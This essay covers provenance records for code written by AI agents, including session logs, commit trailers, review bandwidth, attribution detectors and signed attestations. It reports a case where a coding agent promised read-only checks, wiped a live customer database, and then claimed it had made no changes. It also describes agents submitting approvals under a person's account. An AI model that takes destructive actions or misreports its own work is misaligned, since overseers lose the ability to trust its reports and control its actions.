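# Provenance records that human reviewers will read when AI agents write most code and document changes

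## What is a provenance record, and who is supposed to read it?

*PROV-Overview* (2013), a guide from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the people, activities and materials behind something, which others can use to judge how far to trust it. In software, a provenance record is any record of how a change to a program came about, including who or what made it, on what instructions, with which steps and checks, and who approved it. Programmers have kept such records for decades, mostly for one another. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, now write a large share of new code and also edit documents. They leave far more text behind than a human author would, but people are still responsible for the changes they accept.

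### How a change enters a program

Most programmers keep their code in Git, a free program that stores past versions of every file. Git records edits as commits. GitHub, the hosting site where much of this work takes place, defines a commit in its glossary as an edit to one or more files, saved under a unique ID with the author's name, the time and usually a short message describing the edit. A diff shows which lines were added or removed between two versions. Programmers make new edits on a branch, a parallel version of the code, so that the main version keeps working.

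A pull request is a proposal to merge such a branch into the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it includes a description, comments, commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, on which reviewers can comment. The checks are mostly automated tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outcome with the expected one. Under continuous integration, a server runs these tests whenever somebody commits an edit. A team can also protect its main branch so that GitHub blocks any merge without the required test results or approvals.

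Of these records, the approval contains the least information. Manji's *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that on GitHub it consists of an account, a version of the code, a state and a time. Manji leads a three-person engineering team at a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, and describes an engineer there who approved two changes "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub stored two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

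Reviewers used to keep up with this kind of review without any deliberate plan because experienced engineers got through new code faster than their junior colleagues wrote it, as Osmani (2026) observes in *Agentic Code Review*. Reviewers no longer have that advantage. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, cite GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026.

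### From task to submitted change

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to choose again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, though the phases blend together. According to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*, a person assigns GitHub's Copilot agent a written task. The agent then studies the code, edits files and runs builds and tests in an isolated environment, and ends with a pull request. Some agents also revise their work when a reviewer comments. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that agents may submit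 work under their own account or under the account of the person who started them.

According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the simplest agent loop stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more context. A change therefore usually arrives with the agent's own judgment that it works, and the reviewer has to decide how much to trust it.

The session log also collects the text from each turn of the loop, including the instructions, the model's intermediate reasoning, every tool call and every result. GitHub's *Manage and track agents* describes using such logs to see how Copilot examined the code and checked its edits. The log matters more than a human programmer's notes would, because there may be nobody to fill the gaps once the agent's session ends. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software company JFrog, points out that older controls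 assumed an author who stayed with the change and whom a colleague could question later. The person who set an agent's task is still available, but may never have learned why the agent wrote a particular line.

### A payment service and its retry function

Suppose a payment service sends charge requests to a bank, and its retry function resends a request when no answer comes back. An engineer asks an agent to make this function handle slow replies better. The agent submits a 200-line change that lengthens the waits between attempts, raises the number of attempts from three to five, and adds tests for the new behaviour. Any such function risks charging a customer twice, because if the first request went through and only the reply got lost, a second request takes the money again unless the bank recognises the repeat.

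Besides the diff, the change leaves five records:

- The description, which the agent wrote, gives the purpose of the change, lists the main edits and ends with the remark that all tests pass.
- The trailer is a single line at the end of the commit message, "Assisted-by" followed by the agent's name, in a form that software can read.
- The session log runs to 30,000 words. Somewhere past the middle the agent assumes that the bank ignores a repeated request with the same payment number; it never checks this, and the description leaves it out.
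- The test results list each test with a pass or a fail for the submitted version. Every test passes, and none of them imitates a bank that charges twice.
- The approval holds a colleague's account name, the version approved and the time.

### Four readers

These records have at least four kinds of reader, who come to them at different times and with different questions.

The reviewer is the first reader and has to accept the change, refuse it or ask for more work. For the payment service, the main question is whether a customer could pay twice. One line in the description saying that the agent had assumed, without checking, that the bank drops repeats would probably be enough to raise it. Finding the same fact in the session log would take about two hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Reviewers do not always read even the whole diff. When asked about agent-built changes, one of the two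 engineers on Manji's team answered, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

Months later, a maintainer wants to change the retry function and wonders why it makes five attempts. Git's "blame" feature shows the last commit to touch each line, with its author and date, and from there the maintainer can find the commit message and the pull request. Even before agents, this search often turned up only part of the reason. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) cites research that found the reasons for changes scattered across commits, task descriptions and pull requests. The maintainer needs the reason for one line, and perhaps the alternatives the agent rejected, and can search the log for both.

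The investigator reads the record after a failure. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, a first-hand account from July 2026, shows how useful a session log can be to this reader. Wisp, which sells blogging software, found its live customer database empty. The application's logs and recent code releases did not explain why. One of the team's machines held nearly 2,000 session logs from a coding agent, and a text search for commands that could reset a database found a single file from the right hour. The file contained a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, using a scratch database that it wipes in the process. The agent had given the live database's address for both the database being compared and the scratch database. Seconds earlier it had written that it would run read-only checks, and immediately afterwards it reported, "No changes made: all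 read-only."

Wisp is the only source for this incident, and it published the story on a blog that also promotes its product. But the first new customer account in the emptied database appeared 72 seconds after the command, which is hard to explain otherwise. The log listed the executed commands correctly, but the agent described its own work incorrectly, so an investigator needs the commands themselves and preferably a second source to compare them with. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) used this method on a series of database incidents, comparing an agent's later statements with the commits that corrected earlier fixes to check whether each diagnosis had been correct. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares the session log with other system logs, because a tool call that is missing from the session log but appears in the others can be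 a sign of tampering.

Wisp's log was useful even though nobody had read it before the search. It only had to exist, which was partly luck, as Wisp admits, because the same agent product, Claude Code, deletes its session logs after about 30 days, according to Manji. An investigator who knows what failed and roughly when can search 2,000 files for a handful of commands. The reviewer of the payment change has no failure yet and nothing particular to search for, so they would have to keep reading until they found the unchecked assumption.

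Finally, the auditor asks the same few questions about many changes. Manji's company was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a firm protects its clients' data. It expected to have to show who approved each change, whether the approved version was the one merged, whether the tests passed before the merge, whether anything bypassed the process, and who merged the change. Short, uniform fields suit this reader best. A script making roughly a thousand queries could check the approvals and tests for all 786 of the company's merged pull requests.

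The fields can also mislead. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the company's main branch, excluding routine updates by a bot, had a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made the decision behind some of these approvals and left others to the agent, but kept no list of which was which. The session logs showed that an agent had issued the command, but not whether Manji or the agent had made the decision.

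That gap matters most where rules require an independent check. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) follows a nuclear-industry quality standard that requires someone other than the originator to verify a change. The paper treats the person directing the agent as the author, however much of the code the agent produced. An auditor therefore looks for two names, and the rule works only if a person did the check recorded under the second. Manji's is a single small company, and no auditor has yet ruled on its evidence, but any team whose agents use people's accounts can end up with the same records.

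### What a pull request is for

Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents by vendors, maintainers, practitioners and journalists about how agents are affecting pull requests. They start from the software design principle that each concept in a system should serve at most one purpose, and find that the pull request has five roles. They do not claim to have found every role.

| Role | What the pull request provides | In the payment example |
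|---|---|---|
| Integration | Groups edits that a team tests and merges together | The 200 lines and their tests enter as one unit |
| Review | Lets reviewers inspect and discuss the edits | The diff, the test results and any comments |
| Rationale | Keeps the reasons for making the change and for accepting or rejecting it | The description, with one important assumption left in the session log |
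| Accountability | Records who proposed and who approved the change; access rights control merging | The account names, the trailer and the approval |
| External contribution | Lets someone without write access propose a change | Unused, since the agent works inside the company |

Three of the roles correspond to readers: review to the reviewer, rationale to the later maintainer, and accountability to the auditor. The investigator, who finds out afterwards what went wrong, has no row, although Wisp's session log served that purpose well by explaining an outage in an afternoon. Advocates of saving session logs mostly promise other benefits. Nine of the documents proposed storing the log with each commit; seven gave it a role in review, seven in rationale and two in accountability. In all, 22 documents complained that the prompts and decisions behind agents' code get lost, but Treude and Baltes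 found that none of the 22 had tested whether session records help reviewers find defects. Wisp's experience is good evidence for keeping logs but hardly any evidence for showing them to reviewers.

Developers disagree about which records help reviewers make better decisions. In interviews for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a study of a tool that keeps the history of a programmer's exchanges with an AI, one participant thought such a history could be hard for a reviewer to follow and did not much care about it so long as the code worked. Another expected it to show "which sections to look at more". Both were guessing about their own behaviour. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment with stricter measures, including defects found, false alarms, correct decisions to accept or refuse, and time spent. By those measures, a record is worth including in the payment review if reviewers who have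 it stop the double charge more often than reviewers who lack it, without turning away more sound changes and within the time they have.

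## How much can reviewers read, and how much now reaches them?

Reading a session log leaves a reviewer less time for the diff. Older research on code review gives a rough idea of how much a person can read carefully in a day. Recent counts from GitHub and Meta show far more code arriving than people can read at that pace, although a large study of software firms suggests that volume is only part of the problem.

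### What studies of reviewers found

The most quoted figures on reading speed come from a study at Cisco, published in Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). For ten months SmartBear, a company that sells review software, followed about 50 developers through 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. The main measure, defect density (the number of defects reviewers logged per thousand lines), dropped as changes got larger, and Cohen advised reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400. Reviewers did best below 300 lines an hour. When they went faster than 450, defect density was below average in 87% of cases. After 60 to 90 minutes they found few new defects.

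These numbers are less reliable than their fame suggests. Nobody knew how many defects each change contained, so a low count could mean that the reviewer missed some or that there were few to find. Developers may also read a change quickly because it is simple. SmartBear also had a commercial interest in the findings, because it sold a product to people worried about these problems.

An experiment on file order gives better evidence that attention runs out. GitHub lists the files of a pull request alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) first examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files near the top drew more comments than files further down, even after allowing for factors such as the number of lines added. The researchers then planted two unrelated defects in two files of one change, gave it to 106 participants, and swapped the positions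 of the two files for one group. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. A reviewer who would catch that defect half the time at the top would catch it about a quarter of the time at the bottom.

Google has mostly stayed within such limits by keeping changes small. Sadowski and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed nine million reviewed changes at the company. The median change altered 24 lines, which takes about five minutes to review at 300 lines an hour. The median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing. Google introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, not to catch bugs.

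Developers and managers at Microsoft named finding defects as the main reason for code review. But *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) classified 570 review comments and found that only about 14% concerned defects. Suggestions for improving the code, such as making it more readable, were twice as common. Reviewers also learned about the code by reading it. The number of lines read is therefore a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch. A reviewer could read all 200 lines of the payment service's retry change, leave five comments about naming, and never ask whether a customer might pay twice.

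Reviewers also had trouble with the records around the code well before agents arrived. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) describes a 2016 survey of 911 Microsoft developers, whose top three difficulties were getting timely feedback, dealing with the size of changes, and understanding why they were made. Only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description. Houck also cites research that found developers wanted to spend about 7% of their working time on review. That is 2.8 hours of a 40-hour week, close to what Google's developers were already spending in 2018.

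### What reaches them now

Agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, about six times as many as in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, takes the count from GitHub's annual activity report. Agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over those six months. Treude and Baltes cite a figure of 17 million a month, which is consistent with this growth because an episode description from the podcast AI & I dates it to March.

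GitHub counts only pull requests whose first draft came from an agent it could detect, so the real number is probably higher. It is less clear how many of them need a reviewer, because many repositories belong to one person who can merge an agent's work without review. About 87% of agents' pull requests change several files, compared with 79% of other pull requests, so more of their code appears in the lower file positions where Fregnan's participants overlooked a defect.

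Code review is standard practice at Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average number of significant lines in each change merged by a person rose by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. It attributes more than 80% of the increase to agents. If the two averages describe the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as many lines as a year before. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting. The paper presents Meta's system for merging low-risks changes without a human reader, which gave its authors a reason to stress the backlog, but the volumes come from the company's own records.

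Smaller organisations describe the same pressure in a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe took part and 325 finished. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and stands to gain if buyers believe human reviewers are overwhelmed. Half of the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Of the respondents, 38% said review had slowed down and 25% said it had sped up.

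The survey's answers about understanding are more worrying than those about volume. Some 58% of respondents said they understood the intent of AI-written changes but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how far the effects of a change could spread. This lack of context is partly a problem with records, so more reading time alone would not fix it.

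### How often people take part

In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. Public records on GitHub show much less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in repositories with at least 100 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. People visibly took part in reviewing 15.9% of them, 22.7% had reviews only from other agents, and 61.4% had no recorded review.

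Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the repositories that had both:

| Recorded review | Agents' changes, all repositories | Agents' changes, shared repositories | People's changes, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people and agents | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| By people only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
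| Number of pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

Within the shared repositories, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' changes and 30.8% of people's changes. The overall figure is much lower because of the other repositories, where about three quarters of agents' changes had no recorded review. Differences between projects therefore seem to matter more than any reluctance to look at an agent's work.

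What people wrote in their comments did depend on whether an agent or a person had made the change. In the shared repositories, 25.9% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's changes. Duma and colleagues sorted the comments with text-matching rules, which agreed with manual labels in 96.5% of 800 test cases. Their remaining category, "human review", mixes detailed criticism with remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) because annotators could not agree on how to separate them, so it probably overstates how much evaluation took place.

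But a missing comment is weak evidence that no one reviewed the change. Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed because their data doesn't show whether anyone read the code without commenting. In the payment example, the colleague who approved the retry change might have read the diff for 40 minutes and found nothing to say, but would still not have been counted as a reviewer.

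Developers can also review changes outside pull requests, where counts of pull-request reviews miss them. Treude and Baltes describe Delta, a tool from the code-editor company Zed, in which developers review changes in conversation with an agent and never open a pull request. They raise this problem about a figure from the analytics vendor Faros AI, which found 31.3% more pull requests merged without review at organisations' highest levels of AI use than at their lowest. That number could keep rising as reviewing moves into other tools, even if people read every change.

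The records can also overstate human participation, since some of what looks like it may come from agents working under people's accounts, as at Manji's company. So the 15.9% measures visible human activity, and could overstate or understate how much people read.

### The bandwidth ratio

Oversight bandwidth is the amount of work that people can examine well in a given time. Dividing it by the amount submitted in that time gives the share they can read:

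share read = (reviewers × hours a day × lines an hour) ÷ lines submitted a day

Ten reviewers who each read for one hour a day at Cohen's 300 lines an hour can cover 3,000 lines a day. If 12,000 lines arrive each day, they can read a quarter of them. Those 12,000 lines equal sixty changes the size of the retry change, so forty-five would go unread every day.

One hour a day is generous, since Google's median developer spent about half that, 2.6 hours a week. At that rate, the ten reviewers would cover only 13% of the lines. With the full hour, doubling their reading speed would let them cover half of the lines, but Cisco's reviewers usually logged fewer defects at that pace. Growth like Meta's can put a team in this position within a year. At that growth rate, the same team would have received about 3,900 lines a day a year earlier and could have read more than three quarters of them.

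Session logs make the shortage much worse. Sixty logs of 30,000 words each come to 1.8 million words, which would take 125 hours to read at 240 words a minute, and the team has ten hours. The sixty diffs alone need 40 hours, so requiring reviewers to read both would cut the share of changes they could handle from a quarter to about 6%. A 120-word note on each change would add half an hour of reading in total. Reviewers could read a record for every change only if it were short, though these figures don't show whether such a note would help anyone catch the double charge.

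The ratio is crude because it gives every line equal weight, in both reading time and importance. A faulty line in the retry function can cost customers money, while one in a comment usually costs nothing. A team that can read only a quarter of the lines may still catch most of the serious errors if it picks the right quarter. Reviewers also differ in which code they know. If only two of the ten know the payment code and agents submit 4,000 lines to it in a day, those two can read 600 of them, even if the other eight have time to spare.

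### Is volume the whole problem?

If volume is what overwhelms reviewers, a firm that adopts agents should see longer queues and, before long, hastier reading. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), uses records relevant to both predictions from Jellyfish, an analytics platform for engineering teams. The version revised on 14 November covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026, according to Woodruff's (2026) summary in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

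Because the firms adopted agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare what happened at firms after adoption with what happened over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have developed alike. The economists argue that they would have, because much of the difference in timing came from things like security checks and legal approval, which plausibly had little to do with how a firm was growing.

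After adoption, lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, according to the November figures. Completed tasks rose by only 13.7%, and that estimate was borderline statistically significant. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, much as expected from the bandwidth argument.

Reviews took 58.5% longer, measured from when the reviewer started, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. This contradicts the second prediction, that overloaded reviewers would spend less time on each change and say less about it. Larger changes explain little of this, because lines rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, which makes the average pull request only about 6% longer. The August version of the paper also found that a larger share of changes needed revision.

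Chen and Stratton attribute this to AI affecting the quality of drafts as well as their number, so each draft can need more work before a reviewer will accept it. Other explanations are possible. The 58.5% presumably refers to elapsed time between events on GitHub, which would include hours spent waiting for the author's corrections. AI review tools, which 79.1% of the firms had adopted, may have added some of the comments, although people still wrote most of them. But volume alone does not easily explain the need for more revisions.

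Poor drafts reduce the share of changes that people can read, because reviewers have to go over the same lines again. If half of the sixty daily changes come back once and need a full second reading, the team has 18,000 lines to read instead of 12,000 and covers 17% of them. Better drafts would reduce this load even if agents submitted just as many changes. So would a record that lets the author catch a problem before review, such as the agent's unchecked assumption about the bank.

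Firms can also move people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that after adoption, labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The rise in review nearly matches the growth in lines, so on average these firms seem to have kept the amount of review per line about the same. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written earlier that week that most teams end up rubber-stamping agents' work, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

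It is unclear how far this result extends. Woodruff suspects that firms which pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most, and the paper has no data on outages or other incidents. Its data end in August, so they miss September, when GitHub counted 110 million agent pull requests. The estimates also changed between versions. The August version, with data only up to March, reported a 30% rise in lines and a 23% rise in pull requests. Firms can also move only so many people, since reviewers who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews.

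Firms still have a strong reason to make review faster. In Chen and Stratton's five-year simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. A firm could speed up review by making changes smaller and tests better, or by approving more while reading less. Woodruff points out that the time to approval would fall either way.

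## What do today's records contain?

Records of agents' work now range from one line in a commit message to a signed copy of the whole session. The longer formats hold more of what a reviewer of the payment change would need, but none singles out the agent's unchecked assumption about the bank. Most formats suit the maintainer, the investigator or the auditor better than the reviewer.

### Trailers

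The author of a commit, or the agent's software, writes a trailer at the end of the commit message. Git stores it with the message, so every copy of the repository includes it and a text search can find it years later. "Co-authored-by" lists the agent as a second programmer, while "Assisted-by" lists it as a tool. Both show that AI took part, and sometimes which product, but not what instructions the agent had, what it checked, or how much a person changed afterwards.

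According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), commits by Copilot's cloud agent list the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. An "Agent-Logs-Url" trailer in the commit message gives a permanent link to the session log, which is a fuller record.

Trailers often go missing because the tools make them optional. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases.

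Visual Studio Code has also credited Copilot by mistake. Developers at 3GPP, the mobile-phone standards body, logged a task called *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* because a bug in the editor had added Copilot as co-author of a commit. They wanted to replace the message, which is awkward in Git because it computes a commit's ID from its contents, including the message. Changing the message gives that commit and every later one on the branch a new ID, so any test result or approval filed under the old IDs refers to commits that are no longer on the branch. If the developers left the message alone, an auditor counting AI-written commits by their trailers would include this one.

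### The Linux kernel's experience with Assisted-by

The best-documented use of these labels is in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Contributors mostly email their changes, called patches, to the maintainers of the relevant code.

The Linux kernel project treats responsibility for a patch separately from the tools used to write it. A "Signed-off-by" line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. The line is plain text that anyone can type, not a cryptographic signature. It names the person responsible for the patch but doesn't show whether that person read the code.

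Until October 2026, the Linux kernel project also asked for an "Assisted-by" line. The line originally had to include the agent's name and the model's version. In July, kernel maintainer Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), arguing that product names provided "free advertising to proprietary software companies" and little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated the proposal and mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. Another developer, Konstantin Ryabitsev, had been trying a more informative version that listed what the model had done, such as "design, codegen, tests". The project adopted the short form.

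Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the news site LWN found the tag on only 1,884 of 18,533 patches for version 7.3, or about 10%. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. These figures don't give a compliance rate, because one counts patches and the other counts people, and someone who uses a model may still write some patches without it. But maintainers could clearly learn very little from a missing tag about whether a contributor had used a model.

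Some contributors had never read the disclosure rule, and others feared a backlash against people who use AI. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) adds that some deliberately left out the disclosure tag. About 30 leading developers agreed to drop the tag at a meeting in Prague on 8 October, and the Linux kernel's current guidance no longer mentions it.

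Some maintainers still wanted the information. In *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), a mailing-list discussion of the decision, one wrote that they used it to "decide how to review the patch" and how much priority to give it. They could do this without a tag, as long as they could read the information when the patch arrived. Attendees at the Prague meeting suggested putting it in the cover letter, an introductory email that, unlike the tag, has room for a contributor to explain what the model did. One developer in the discussion asked how much help from a model called for the tag, since it could apply equally to a patch that a model wrote in one go and to one that a person then checked closely.

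A defender of the tag replied that people can spot and search for a standard line much more easily than a vague paragraph. That matters most to someone looking back over thousands of commits. Cover letters usually stay in the email archive, so the kernel's choice helps the reviewer more than the maintainer who comes to the code years later.

LLVM, a large compiler project, asks for the same trailer. Treude and Baltes quote its policy as saying that labelling "is intended to facilitate reviews", but only experiments with reviewers can show whether it does.

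### Identifying agents without a label

If people leave out trailers, software might still recognise an agent's work from its style. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) describes a classifier trained on 33,580 pull requests by five agents, using features such as the length of commit messages and the number of bullet points in descriptions. It identified the right agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, a measure that combines precision (the share of the classifier's answers that are right) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). It did much worse on Claude Code, missing 43% of its pull requests. The test included no pull requests by people, so it doesn't show whether the classifier can tell agents from people.

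*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human and removed explicit marks such as trailers, product names and links to vendors' tools. Its system distinguished agents from people with an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced sample. Nearly all of the signal for recognising individual agents came from descriptions and commit messages, and the code contributed little. Someone who rewrites the agent's description in their own words therefore removes much of the evidence. Ghaleb also found that at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human disclosed an agent's help in their text.

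The results look much weaker when agents' work is rare. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the agents' signatures and tested detectors on repositories they had not seen in training. About 6% of the test commits had originally carried an agent's signature. The best detector's precision was at most 0.332, so at least two-thirds of the commits it flagged were labeled as human-written.

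The share of changes made by agents could by itself explain much of the gap between 0.89 and 0.332. Suppose agents made 60 of 1,000 changes, and a detector has a precision and recall of 0.89 on equal numbers of agent and human changes. It would catch about 53 of the 60 but also flag about 103 of the 940 human changes, for a precision of 34%. If agents made 400 of the 1,000, close to their recent share of GitHub's pull requests, precision would rise to 84%, but about one in six flagged changes would still be human-made.

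Some of the detector's apparent errors may not be errors, because Horikawa and colleagues had to label every commit without a recognised signature as human, even if an agent wrote it. The detector's true score could be better than 0.332, but checking this would require records of which unsigned commits agents wrote, and those records are missing.

Detectors can also lose accuracy over time and work poorly on new products. One that relied on the words in the message and the diff, and had seen no Claude Code commits in training, rated a Claude Code commit as more likely to be an agent's than a human commit only 52.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For Copilot, a detector's score fell from 83% to 61% within ten months, as fewer Copilot commits carried a standard template, and later recovered. A better model may not solve this, since GPT-6 Sol, with no training for the task, ranked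 commits about as well as the specialised detectors.

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over a pull request to an open-source media player. It added 8,770 lines across 95 files, none of them signed by an agent. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that they had used AI only for autocompletion. No surviving record could show who was right. A detector of AI-generated code can help a maintainer choose which commits to look at first, but it cannot replace attribution that the coding tool records as the code is written.

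### Line-level attribution

A trailer covers an entire commit, even if a person wrote half of it. Such mixtures are common: Horikawa and colleagues cite research in which 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code had gone through further changes. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), an open specification from the company behind the Cursor code editor, therefore records where each range of lines came from. A range can be human, AI, mixed or unknown. For the payment change, a record might look like this:

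```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7c1e9a52-3b1d-4f0e-9a64-2d5f8e3b7c10",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-18T10:42:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "9f4c2e7" },
  "files": [
    {
      "path": "payments/retry.py",
      "conversations": [
        {
          "url": "urn:example:session-8841",
          "contributor": { "type": "ai" },
          "ranges": [{ "start_line": 31, "end_line": 110 }]
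        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

An agent wrote lines 31 to 110 of the retry file during session 8841; the "url" field would normally hold a web address for that conversation. To trace a line, the maintainer runs Git's blame feature on it, looks up the record for the commit that Git returns, and finds the range that contains the line. This shows very precisely where the line came from. It doesn't help the reviewer much in checking for double charges, and Cursor explicitly excludes code quality from the specification's scope.

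The record's usefulness depends on whether its link still works and where it is stored. If the company deletes session 8841 after 30 days, the maintainer can still learn that an agent wrote the line, but not why. Agent Trace lets each tool choose where to store the records, such as in a local file, a database or Git notes. Git notes attach text to a commit without changing its ID. An ordinary clone of a repository doesn't include the notes unless somebody configures Git to fetch them, so a team can lose its attribution by moving to a new machine.

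When programmers rebase a branch, Git reapplies its commits on top of a newer version of the code and gives them new IDs, but the attribution records still refer to the old IDs. Agent Trace does not yet specify how to handle this, but it allows an optional hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text of a range of lines, which can help a tool find lines that have moved. The specification is still an early draft, and its sample records give their version as "0.1.0", which its own schema rejects.

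Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, uses Git notes to record which lines agents wrote. Agents report their edits as they make them, and the extension saves the resulting line ranges when the programmer commits. It also tries to carry the notes over when a rebase changes the commit IDs. Any tool of this kind depends on detecting AI edits as they happen, so if a programmer copies a function from a chatbot in a web browser and pastes it into the file, the tool may well record the programmer as the author.

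### Session checkpoints and conversation threads

Entire, a company that makes tools for working with agents, stores the session as well as the attribution. Treude and Baltes describe how its software saves a checkpoint with each agent-generated commit. The checkpoint contains the transcript, prompts, files the agent touched, tool calls and amount of text the model processed. The software stores it on a separate branch of the same repository, which keeps it near the code but out of the diff.

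A checkpoint for the payment change would include the agent's unchecked assumption along with the rest of the log, but a log that long may not help reviewers find more errors. The advantage for the maintainer and the investigator is clearer, because the team no longer depends, as Wisp did, on a log that happens to survive on somebody's laptop.

Saving complete session logs can expose sensitive data. An agent that reads a configuration file or queries a database may copy a password or customer details into its log. If the checkpoint goes into the repository, everyone with access to the repository can read that data, and Git is designed to keep old versions. A team that saves sessions needs to remove such data first, so the saved log may be incomplete.

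Zed's Delta also records the review. In its conversations, a reviewer can open a side thread with its own working copy of the code, ask the agent to explain or revise something, and leave comments that stay attached to the code as it changes. The record grows as people work and includes the reviewer's questions as well as the programmer's instructions. A reviewer of the retry function could ask what happens if the bank receives the same request twice. But they would have to think of the question first, and they would still need to check the agent's answer against the code or the bank's documentation.

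Zed hosts these threads itself, outside GitHub, so a team that stopped using Delta would need to export them. Delta entered public beta in September 2026. Zed had already turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, and 33 people had committed 570 changes there by 16 September. The company still accepts pull requests for its editor because outside contributors rely on them.

### Signed attestations

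Anyone who can edit a commit message or log file can alter the records described so far. An attestation adds a cryptographic signature. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the attestation hasn't changed since it was signed. In-toto, an open framework for recording how people and tools produce software, gives each attestation the same basic structure: a hash that identifies the file or version concerned, the type of claim, and the claim itself.

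SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a widely used claim about how a program was built. When a build service turns source code into a finished program, it signs a statement of which source it used, with which settings, and on which system. Teams usually store the statement next to the program or in a public log. An investigator can then check whether the program running in production came from the source version that a colleague approved.

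For the payment change, the testing service could sign a statement that every test passed on version 9f4c2e7. A valid signature would prove that whoever held the service's key made that statement about that exact version, and that nobody has altered the statement since. The signature would still be valid even though the tests would miss the double charge, so it would not prove that the change is correct.

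A signature also doesn't make the statement true. An agent that can use the key can sign anything, so SLSA's strictest build level requires the service to keep its signing key away from the build steps that users define. People's keys have a similar weakness. If Manji's agent had signed its approvals with Manji's key, the signatures would not have helped an auditor determine who had made each decision.

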